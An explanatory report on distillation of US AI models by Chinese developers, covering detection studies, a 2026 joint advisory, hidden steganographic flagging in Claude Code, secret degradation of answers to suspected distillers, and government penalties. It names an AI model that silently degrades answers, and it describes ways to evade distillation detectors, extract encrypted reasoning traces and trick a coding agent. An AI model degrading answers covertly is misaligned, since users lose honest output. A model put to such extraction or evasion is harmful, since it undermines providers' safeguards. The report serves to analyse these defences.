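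| The same problems mixed half and half with ordinary prompts | 50–96% | 7.6 |
| Maths problems that a model rewrote in the style of real users | Evaded every detector | 4.4 |
| Real users' prompts, with extra weight on maths | 4% or less | 2.2 |

Campaigns that escaped detection lost at least 58% of the benefit. But this result comes from one very small student model that started with almost no mathematical skill. Another student that already had the skill learned as much from the disguised campaigns as from the obvious ones, because it only needed to learn the format of the answers. Chinese developers start from strong base models, so they might lose less of the benefit by disguising their campaigns than the table suggests.

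The test was also easier than a provider's real task because colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts examined. When their share fell to 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms rare. In the base-rate example above, the share is at most 0.5%. Building up traffic slowly also helped a distiller avoid detection, because its own requests became part of the monitor's baseline for normal traffic. This cut the best detector's success rate from 98% to 32%.

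The detectors also failed to distinguish distillation from benchmarking. In the development data, a customer running a public maths test from three or ten accounts triggered one detector about 80% of the time, as often as a distillation campaign did. Relays may be impossible to detect from their prompts alone, because the prompts come from real users, but Khilar didn't test a relay.

A provider is much more likely to find a campaign's accounts once it has identified some of them by other means. In the timing study, Khilar started with 20% of a campaign's accounts and ranked all the others by how closely their activity fitted that of the known accounts. For several kinds of account-switching software, the rankings scored between 0.92 and 1.00 within 20 minutes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every campaign account ranked above every unrelated one. The tests used a live server with 742 accounts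 and records from a commercial AI service with up to 3,069 accounts. In those records, Khilar also found two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that seemed to be sharing requests in rotation. Without any starting accounts, Khilar could not find rotation rings planted in the same records.

A distiller can avoid the timing test by giving each copy of its program one account and never switching. This doesn't reduce its throughput when rate limits are loose. When they are tight and the distiller can run few copies at once, its throughput falls to between 55% and 61% of what it would otherwise be. Rate limits are therefore more useful as part of a monitoring system than alone. But the test can't distinguish a distillation campaign from a legitimate company that spreads work over several keys because, as Khilar notes, timing shows that accounts share machinery but not why.

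### The joint advisory of September 2026

In an advisory published on 8 September, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) accused six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

| Company | Period | Models it distilled, according to the agencies | Purpose |
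|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agentic tasks, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since mid-2025 | GPT-4o for Kimi K2, Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and many others | Software engineering and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation, for Qwen |
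| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models, and Claude Code | Reasoning and software engineering, for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models and several versions of GPT-5 | Coding and agentic tasks, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies also say that the companies use central software to choose between direct APIs, cloud platforms and resellers based on price, quality and remaining quota. The software switches routes when a provider blocks one, and strips identifying details from requests. They also say that StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and spread its sessions among them, and that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

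They make three recommendations to American AI companies:

- Look for unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, using the warning signs described earlier.
- Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training.
- Share information with other developers, cloud platforms and resellers, so that they can recognise a campaign that spreads its requests among them.

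The advisory is more specific about what the companies did than about how the agencies know. In the attribution section, the agencies name models and skills but don't explain how investigators connected the requests to each company. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction and only infer that the government was aware. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but they don't estimate that cost.

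The advisory is only partly independent confirmation, because some of its details, such as MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model, repeat what Anthropic had already reported. It adds StepFun, for which Anthropic had published no figures, and extends the accusations to models from Google and xAI.

The lists also contain mistakes. DeepSeek supposedly distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so no access restriction could have kept it from Moonshot. These errors make the individual entries less reliable, but they don't refute the general accusation, which fits the other evidence.

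The agencies conclude from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. Scale is weak evidence for that, because a company can collect large amounts of data that add little to its models.

### Identity checks

Help Net Security reports that the agencies also recommend stronger identity verification. Anthropic had already tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

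A document check can establish who opened an account, but not who uses it later. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that sellers offer Claude accounts on the shopping site Taobao and through illicit marketplaces on Telegram. A seller can pay a real person in a supported country to pass the check and then hand over the password. Anthropic's spokesman, Michael Aciman, said the company combines identity verification with a range of other detection systems.

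The value of a check depends on how soon the provider closes the account. If verification added $10 to the price of an account, 25,000 accounts would cost another $250,000, or less than a cent for each of 28.8 million exchanges. But if Anthropic closed every account after two hours, an account that sent 26 requests a day would complete only about two exchanges, and the check would add almost $5 to the cost of each. The distiller could reduce that to 26 cents by sending 470 requests a day from each account, enough to complete about 39 exchanges in two hours, but heavy use from a new account is one of the agencies' warning signs.

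Stricter checks also burden honest customers. A student may have no company documents, and a programmer trying out an API may choose a competitor that asks for less. A provider can reduce this burden by asking for more proof only when a customer requests a higher usage limit. But a distiller that spreads its use across thousands of accounts may never need a higher limit, so it could avoid the extra checks.

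### Sharing information between companies

A distiller that divides its requests among Claude, GPT and Gemini leaves part of the evidence with each provider. Cloud platforms and resellers hold more of it, such as who paid for an account that reached Claude through Amazon. Companies can combine this evidence by exchanging what the agencies call indicators: internet addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns. If Google finds 30 accounts that collect reasoning data through one server, Anthropic can check which accounts use the same server to reach Claude. Those accounts could be the starting group that Khilar's timing method needs.

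Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Didit mentions a brief on distillation from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies haven't said how much information they share or how many accounts they have closed as a result.

SecureWorld points out that the agencies don't say who should organise the exchange or what legal protection its members would have. Because the members would be competitors, they could face an antitrust complaint if they jointly decided which customers to refuse. It is safer for each to receive the indicators and decide for itself. They would also be sharing information about customers, most of whom are probably not distilling if Qian is right about the resellers.

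Sharing indicators between providers could also spread mistakes. A thousand programmers and one distiller may reach Claude through the same reseller's server, and if Anthropic reports the server's address, other providers may block them all. If one provider wrongly flags a company, every other provider could come to suspect it, and the company could have nobody to appeal to. Server addresses also go out of date quickly, since a reseller can rent a new server in minutes. Timing patterns and repeated prompts probably stay useful for longer, but prompts are harder to share because they may contain customers' data.

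### The hidden code in Claude Code

A transfer station hides where its customers are, but settings on their computers can reveal this. Claude Code runs on the programmer's machine, and from version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026, it secretly checked for such signs. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, when people used a proxy, the tool checked whether their computer was set to the time zone of Shanghai or Urumqi, whether they sent requests through a Chinese web address, or whether they had a connection to a Chinese AI developer.

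The tool reported what it found by making barely perceptible changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with each request. Hiding a message inside another this way is called steganography. Anthropic presumably chose it because a reseller can easily delete a separate label but has to pass on the prompt for Claude to work. The method could help Anthropic find transfer stations, but it was a poor test for distillation because it would have marked a student in Shanghai doing homework and missed a distiller who called the API from their own scripts instead of through Claude Code.

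A Reddit user exposed the code at the end of June, about three months after it first appeared. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the code an "experiment". Anthropic removed it after criticism. An employee said it had already been due for removal, according to it-daily.

People objected mainly to the secrecy. Time zones are not very sensitive, and websites routinely read them. But Malwarebytes argued that programmers who let Claude Code read their files and run commands on their computers expect bugs and perhaps some usage statistics, not a hidden channel. Users outside China had reason to worry too, because the discovery showed that Anthropic was willing to put undisclosed reporting into a tool they had installed.

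The check was useful only while it was secret. If Anthropic had disclosed it in its privacy terms, resellers would have told their customers to change the time zone, which takes a few seconds. Once the check became public, it stopped being useful and gave Anthropic's critics in Beijing an argument against the company. Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, writes that the controversy prompted the Chinese government to issue a rare warning that Claude Code posed a serious threat.

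## Hiding the model's reasoning and altering its answers

A provider that can't tell who is behind an account can still make its model's answers less useful as training data. It can hide the model's reasoning from every customer, or give worse answers to customers it suspects of distillation. Hiding the reasoning seems to hinder a rival most in mathematics and much less in programming, where the finished code is good training data by itself.

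### Why reasoning traces are valuable

The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, from which a student model learns little about solving other problems. A reasoning trace of several thousand tokens shows which methods the teacher tried and where and how it corrected mistakes, and the student learns to imitate all of it.

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) found that a student model scored 67.8% on mathematical reasoning after ordinary distillation, but only 31.4% when the teacher's answers came without the chain of thought. Its code generation did not suffer. The students came from the same model family as the teacher and trained on whatever they received, so the test provides little evidence about a rival that adapts to the defence.

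OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a study in which a teacher model worked through programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on the results. One copy trained on the exact reasoning traces. The other trained on the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer normally sees. After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

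The result changed after both students went through reinforcement learning. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with the traces then did better only when the models could use the most computing power OpenAI tested. With less, the other student did better. OpenAI still concludes that protecting traces can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. But Chinese developers also use reinforcement learning, so hiding traces may hinder them less than a comparison after fine-tuning alone would suggest, though they would still need the chips for the extra training.

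### From open traces to encrypted ones

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning and showed customers a summary instead. DeepSeek let customers read R1's reasoning in January 2025, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month later. By the middle of 2025, however, Anthropic and Google had switched to summaries for their newer models. This also affects honest customers, who can no longer read the full reasoning to find out why a model made a mistake but still pay for the hidden tokens.

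The provider can't throw the reasoning away, because the model may need it again. Suppose Claude is halfway through repairing a program and asks to see another file. The customer's software sends the file in a new request, along with the whole conversation so far. Claude works better if it can also see its earlier reasoning, so the API returns the reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software stores and sends back without being able to read it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, this also saves the provider from storing the reasoning.

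In August 2026, security researchers published weaknesses in how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google handled these blocks. The weaknesses had let customers recover hidden reasoning. The researchers had warned the companies first, and their attacks no longer worked by the time they published.

Rivals were already trying to do the same. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent OpenAI 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern. OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Anthropic, Moonshot recovered full traces from Claude's encrypted reasoning.

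### The defences introduced in autumn 2026

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that each reasoning block comes back with the same messages, tools and system prompt that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. Customers can choose to have the affected reasoning dropped instead, in which case Claude answers without it.

The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four other models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it found the most distillation among them. But exempting older accounts makes them more valuable to distillers, and the merchants who supply transfer stations could charge more for them.

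OpenAI introduced similar protections with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* describes them in some detail.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The customer changes an earlier message | Returns an error or drops the reasoning, as the customer chooses | Drops the reasoning that followed the message |
| The customer sends the reasoning to an older model | Drops it, starting with reasoning from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Prevents older models with weaker safeguards from reading it |
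| Another account sends the reasoning | Drops it on some recent models, unless the accounts are linked | Restricts reuse between organisations |
| A request tries to extract the reasoning | Two-stage classifier | Trains the model to refuse, and runs classifiers on requests and answers |

Tying reasoning to one account also makes closing accounts more effective. Before, a distiller who lost an account could still use another one to try to extract the reasoning from saved encrypted blocks. On the models covered by this rule, the blocks are useless for that purpose once Anthropic has closed the original account and any accounts linked to it.

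The classifier looks for requests that try to draw out the full reasoning, directly or indirectly. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic had internal and external teams attack it, then fixed the workarounds they found. As of October, it covered Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic plans to add it to any future model strong enough to attract distillers. Anthropic says the safety system mentioned earlier, which has a similar two-stage design, adds only about 1% to the computation required. The computation needed to scan traffic is therefore unlikely to limit this defence.

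Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks. Suppose an extraction attempt costs 10 cents and one in 100 succeeds. Each trace then costs the distiller $10 if the provider charges for every attempt, but 10 cents if it charges only for those that succeed. The charge matters less to a reseller that pays with stolen cards. Honest customers whose requests are wrongly blocked have to pay and get nothing in return, although KultureGeek says that Anthropic charges only where it believes its filters are wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

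The changes also burden developers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons. A long programming session may contain more text than a model can handle, so the customer's software replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic says this is probably the most common reason that software needs adjusting, and it offers its own summarising tool. Dropping the reasoning keeps old software running, but Claude may then produce many more tokens, and the customer pays for them.

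### What the claimed effects mean

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards had reduced "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times. The figure does not cover final answers or finished programs, so the claim could be true even if a rival still collects millions of them.

Anthropic measured the fall in extraction on its own platform, and no outsider has audited the result. The company can count only the extraction it recognises, so the total would omit any done by a method its staff haven't discovered. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system.

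Some of the extraction may have moved to OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report in The Information, a technology publication, that Anthropic's restrictions pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards GPT-6 Astra, whose defences were looser at the time. The report relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has published records that confirm it. The Information has also reported that hidden reasoning is causing DeepSeek difficulties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Both reports could be true if DeepSeek found a substitute for Claude that was worse or harder to use.

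OpenAI had six AI models automatically attack its own models and adapt their attempts to the responses. On average, 54.0% of attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards recovered reasoning from an earlier request, compared with 0.2% of attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra with the new safeguards. For reasoning produced in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports.

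If those rates applied to each attempt by a real distiller, collecting 10,750 traces, the size of the Shanghai training set, would once have taken about 20,000 attempts and would now take about 1.2 million with the more effective attack. That is still well within the size of the campaigns Anthropic has described, so OpenAI would also have to close accounts quickly. The comparison is limited because OpenAI tested a new model and new safeguards together, and because automated attackers may be less inventive than a company whose next model depends on the data.

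Anthropic's measures might cost it about 5% to 7% of its revenue, Hindustan Times reports. The company says it has blocked trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, according to The Tribune. If the classifier really is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, innocent customers would account for only a small part of the lost revenue, unless the ones it flags spend far more than average. Most of the loss would then come from distillers and the reseller networks that carry their requests, including any revenue from those networks' other customers, who may also have been paying for Claude.

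Anthropic expects that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards", as quoted in ChinaTalk's analysis of how a slowdown by American developers would affect Chinese ones. OpenAI expects distillation attempts to become more sophisticated, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

### Reconstructed reasoning

A rival doesn't need the real reasoning trace if it can produce a good imitation. It can collect many questions, traces and answers from an open-weight reasoning model, whose traces anyone can read, and use them to train a second model to write a plausible trace from a question, its answer and a short summary of the reasoning. The rival then gives this second model questions that Claude or GPT has answered, along with the answers and the summaries that the API displays, and trains a student model on the traces it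 produces.

ChinaTalk reports that student models trained on such reconstructions improved dramatically. The method also avoids most of the new defences. The rival asks ordinary questions and never tries to decrypt anything, so a classifier for extraction attempts has nothing to detect.

Reconstructed reasoning is probably least useful on the hardest problems, where a rival most needs a stronger teacher. The model that writes the trace starts with the answer. If it couldn't have solved the problem itself, it may write plausible but invalid steps that end at the correct answer. A student trained on many such traces may learn to justify answers more than to find them. The rival can reduce this risk by having another model check each step, but that model must be capable enough to detect the mistakes.

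### Code and actions stay visible

Hiding reasoning works best when the answer reveals little about how the model reached it, which is not the case in programming. In the calendar example from the first section, the teacher has to send the customer's software instructions for which file to open, which lines to change and when to run the test. The provider can hide why the teacher chose those lines, but not the instructions themselves, because the software has to carry them out.

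ChinaTalk points out that most of the important coding tools run on the developer's own machine. Even when a tool runs on Anthropic's servers, as web search does, the response shows that Claude called it. A rival can therefore record the full sequence of actions and use it as in the calendar example, without seeing the hidden reasoning. This may explain why Jiang found that removing the chain of thought did not affect students' coding.

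Much of the distillation Anthropic has reported was of this kind. MiniMax, which accounted for most of the exchanges disclosed in February, focused on agentic coding, in which a model carries out a programming task over many steps. Alibaba's summer campaign also targeted software engineering and other long tasks. The 90–99% fall therefore provides little evidence about the skill rivals seem to want most.

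Anthropic may also have tried to make recorded coding sessions less useful for training rival models. Locoremind's *Security Deep Dive*, an unofficial analysis of Claude Code, describes a setting that adds definitions of fake tools to a request, so that a model trained on the recorded sessions would learn to call tools that don't exist. Another setting replaces the text between tool calls with summaries. The analysis is weak evidence of what Anthropic uses. A careful rival could remove the fake tools, since it knows which tools its own software provides.

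### Weaker models and degraded answers

A provider can also answer a suspected distiller's queries with a less capable model. This would harm the distiller's training data in the same way as when dishonest resellers swap in a weaker model.

In June 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 safeguards that could alter or degrade answers to suspicious requests without notifying the customer. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to WinBuzzer (2026). Researchers objected strongly, and within days Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong trade-off". It said it would instead send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the customer each time.

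WinBuzzer describes the safeguard as a measure against distillation, but Anthropic announced it as a safeguard for "frontier LLM development", which is much broader. An engineer who asks Fable for help with software that trains large models isn't distilling Fable, but may be doing the kind of work the safeguard was meant to restrict.

Secret degradation is especially harmful to research. If a university compared Fable with two other models on 1,000 programming problems, and Fable's safeguards weakened 40 of its answers, the university would publish a score up to four percentage points too low and have no way to know why. Researchers are at greater risk than the small share of affected traffic suggests, because people who test and build models are much more likely than others to send requests that look suspicious.

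A visible notice solves that problem but helps distillers, who can discard the weaker answers and rewrite their requests until the notices stop. Anthropic warned that visible safeguards may be easier to get around and may cause more false positives while it adjusts its classifiers. Three months after the apology, the joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless recommended subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. A provider that follows this advice will also mislead some honest customers.

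### Sampling that spoils training data

Researchers have looked for ways to alter answers so that they remain correct but make poor training data. One of the best-known methods is *antidistillation sampling*, which changes how the teacher model picks each token. A 2025 paper of the same name introduced it for reasoning traces.

The provider begins with a small model of its own, the proxy, which stands in for the unknown student. It makes a second copy of the proxy and adjusts the copy's parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a task such as maths. Whenever the teacher is about to write a token, the provider asks both versions how likely they think each candidate $v$ is, and calculates

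$$\Delta(v)=\frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(v)-\log p_{\text{proxy}}(v)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the adjustment. If $\Delta(v)$ is positive, the worse version likes the token more than the original does. To a close approximation, this also means that training the proxy on that token would make it worse. The teacher then chooses its next token with probability

$$p(v)\propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\Delta(v)\right)$$

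Here $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method favours harmful tokens. At $\lambda=0$, the teacher writes normally.

Suppose the teacher would normally write "so" with a probability of 50%, "therefore" with 40% and something else with 10%. If $\tau$ is 1 and $\lambda\Delta$ is −0.3 for "so", 0.4 for "therefore" and zero for the rest, the probabilities become 35%, 56% and 9%. The sentence means the same either way. Over thousands of tokens, small changes like this can make a trace much less useful to a student.

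In a talk, Zico Kolter, one of the method's developers, compared students trained on traces from teachers that were 80% accurate on maths problems. The student trained on altered traces scored about 45%, while the one trained on ordinary traces scored 62%. That loss is considerable, though smaller than the one Jiang measured when the traces were missing altogether.

The method can also make answers worse for honest users. The experiment compares two ways of sampling at the same teacher accuracy, so a provider can't use the 80% figure to work out how much accuracy it would lose by turning the method on. A higher $\lambda$ harms student models more but moves the teacher further from its best answer. The text can also become strange. Kolter showed a trace about middle-school students' money problems that suddenly mentioned XML-RPC, a way for computer programs to communicate. He expected that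 someone could get around the method by filtering out such passages.

A rival can also choose which examples to learn from. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) models distillation as a game between a teacher that has to stay useful and a student that adapts by giving more weight to the most valuable examples. A defence that looks strong against a student that trains on everything may be weaker against a student that adapts in this way. The paper also derives a defence, Product-of-Experts, which suppresses the outputs that would help a student most. It only requires running the models normally, so it is simpler to use than methods that compute gradients.

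Sampling methods can alter long reasoning traces the most, but OpenAI and Anthropic no longer show those traces. The methods would be more useful to a provider that wants customers to be able to read the reasoning. They can alter code only a little, because a program has to pass its tests and customers would be annoyed if the provider made the rest of it much worse.

### Watermarks as evidence of copying

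A watermark may help to prove distillation later, though it doesn't prevent it. In a common design, the provider uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary in half at every step, and makes the teacher slightly more likely to output tokens from one half, called the green list. Readers don't notice this preference, but a student that trains on enough of the text may pick it up.

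The provider can test for it by having the suspected student write a long text and counting the green tokens. If the text has $n$ tokens, of which $g$ are green, and the green list covers half the vocabulary, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{g-n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

A student not trained on watermarked text would choose green tokens about half the time. If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are green, $z$ is 4, and a score that high would occur by chance in about one case in 30,000. The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, so the provider has to leave out repeated phrases. The provider can generate as much text as it needs if the student is open-weight, as many of the leading Chinese models are.

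Evidence like this would be stronger than a chatbot introducing itself as Claude, but it wouldn't settle a lawsuit. The student model might have learned the preference from watermarked answers that other people posted online. A rival can also weaken the watermark by having another model rephrase the answers before training, though this adds a processing step. Code is harder to watermark than prose because the rules of a programming language often leave only one sensible next token. If the provider shows its secret key to an outside expert to prove its case, it has to keep the key from reaching future distillers.

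## Government penalties behind the companies' rules

Proof that a rival copied a model is of little use to a provider that can't punish the rival. A contract binds only the customers who accepted it, and a lawsuit is a weak remedy even against them. The US government, by contrast, can cut off a Chinese developer's access to American chips, freeze a reseller's money and prosecute people who never agreed to any terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic both complained to Congress in 2026, but by early December the government had not announced a penalty against any company for distillation.

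Sanctions are most useful against foreign companies that depend on American ones. If the Treasury blocked a transfer station in Singapore, Anthropic, Amazon and the American card networks could no longer legally deal with it. Its bank would probably close its account too, because the bank needs American partners to handle dollars. But sanctions would have little effect on a small reseller in China that takes yuan through a payment app, and it could reopen under another name.

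Criminal law can also reach people who never signed a contract. The commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld computer-fraud convictions of people who had used others' credentials to log in to a state website. A distiller that returns under a false name after a ban is in a similar position. If its engineers live in China, though, an indictment would mainly restrict where they can travel, because China has no extradition treaty with the United States. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, says existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are probably too weak against campaigns on this scale.

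### What Washington has done and what it has threatened

| Date (2026) | Step | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | A House committee approves the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | None unless it becomes law |
| 23 April | The White House issues a memorandum on distillation | Directs federal agencies; no penalties |
| 24 April | The State Department reportedly sends Beijing a formal message and tells its diplomats to warn other governments | Diplomatic only |
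| June | A presidential memorandum tells officials to help companies protect their models | Directs officials; no penalties |
| July | Commerce Department officials raise distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu | No commitments from China |
| 21–23 July | Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions and export blacklisting | A threat, under powers the government already has |
| 8 September | Three agencies publish their joint advisory | Recommendations only |
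| 22 October | Two House members introduce the AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary standards if it becomes law |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department restricts the renting of advanced chips overseas | Binding, but not a penalty for distillation |

Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) records that the April memorandum, NSTM-4, went to the heads of federal departments and agencies. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major US response to the companies' complaints. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, committed the administration to telling American developers what it knew about distillation campaigns and helping them coordinate their defences. On penalties, he promised only to "explore a range of measures". He also conceded that models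 distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Defense One (2026).

The threats became more specific in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On 21 July Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and said the government was "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). He may have meant statistical watermarks or looser signs, such as models that introduce themselves as Claude. A day later Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Moonshot said K3's improvements came from a new architecture, not distillation (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*).

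Bessent's post on 23 July threatened only companies whose distillation campaigns "cross the line into IP theft". Lawyers disagree about where that line is, and whether distillation can cross it at all. Commerce Department officials gave Chinese regulators a similar warning in Chengdu that month, saying that some collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual-property theft, The Straits Times reports. The Treasury could impose sanctions without first proving IP theft in court, but Bessent's wording left it free to do nothing.

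### What a place on the Entity List would change

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. The department usually refuses the licence. A listing makes it harder for a Chinese AI developer to buy servers, advanced chips and chip-design software.

A listed company could still train on the exchanges it has saved, publish the resulting model and buy more exchanges through a transfer station. The listing might not prohibit Anthropic from selling the company API access, because the department has generally treated the use of software on someone else's computer as a service, not an export. But according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, American cloud companies and API resellers would have to screen their customers more carefully. Many would presumably refuse a listed company.

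Two of the companies that Anthropic accuses were already on the list. The Commerce Department added Zhipu in January 2025 for research that it said supported China's military, about a year and a half before the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu. It added SenseTime in 2019, before the company allegedly bought its Claude conversations. The department listed both for reasons other than distillation, so these cases provide little evidence about whether the threat of a listing deters distillation, though they suggest that a listing doesn't stop it.

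Blocking sanctions are much stronger. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president who has declared a national emergency can freeze a foreign company's American assets and bar Americans from doing business with it. Such an order would clearly cover API sales, as well as payments, hosting and licences.

The government has not publicly used either power against a distiller. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no Entity List action over distillation as of mid-October. On 23 November the department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the list for reasons unrelated to distillation. One was Megaspeed, a data-centre company suspected of helping to supply China with restricted chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes that case and the new rule on overseas chips.

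For part of the year, government policy on chips favoured a company that was allegedly distilling. Licensing records show that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 75,000 advanced chips to Alibaba. According to Anthropic, Alibaba had been running a distillation campaign against Claude since 22 April. Anthropic didn't make that accusation until June, and none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Still, the government could withhold such approvals. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from a Washington think tank, recommends that the response to distillation also cover access to chips.

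The rule of 16 November closes part of the market in rented chips. It covers certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, and some operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule may delay Chinese companies' models, but it is a poor deterrent against distillation because it applies to these companies whether or not they distill.

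### The bills in Congress

The main proposal is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Two Michigan Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced it on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43–0, according to The Lobby (2026), a website that tracks legislation. FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, argues that distillation lets Chinese developers get around export controls on chips by copying American models instead of training their own.

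The original text defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation, to develop or improve another model, by any of three routes:

- getting around access controls, identity checks or location bans
- using fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- breaking terms that specifically prohibit using the outputs to train another model

Officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume, their coordination, their focus on particular skills, and their timing relative to the development of another model.

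The bill would therefore attach federal penalties to terms that private companies write. If OpenAI rewrote its terms to prohibit more kinds of training, more foreign companies would be at risk of sanctions, without a vote in Congress. The definition may also miss companies that buy recorded conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did, because it depends on how the attacker queried the model, and a buyer may never have queried it. The government might have to pursue the sellers instead. The bill does cover foreign businesses that knowingly provide accounts to get around location bans, but it exempts services that only help people in China reach the open internet.

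If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027 as introduced, the State Department would have had until 30 June to determine who had carried out such attacks, and would then have published a list of attackers. By 30 July, a committee of officials would have had to vote on adding companies to the Entity List, along with affiliates of which they owned at least half. The vote would have covered only attacks after the assessment was complete. If the department had used all its time, the committee would have had 30 days of conduct to consider, and the campaigns of 2026 wouldn't have counted. The president could still have imposed blocking sanctions for those campaigns, but wouldn't have had to.

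Just Security defends that discretion, arguing that a president who can delay sanctions can offer to do so in return for an end to the false accounts. If sanctions were automatic, Chinese companies would have nothing to gain by negotiating. The argument works only if the companies believe that sanctions will eventually follow. Sceptics cite a long history of weak American responses to Chinese intellectual-property theft.

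As of early December, there was no sign that either chamber had passed the bill. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders agreed in early December to include three China bills in that package: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. All three concern chips or chipmaking equipment. If H.R. 8283 doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The unanimous committee vote suggests that it could survive the Democrats' takeover of both chambers.

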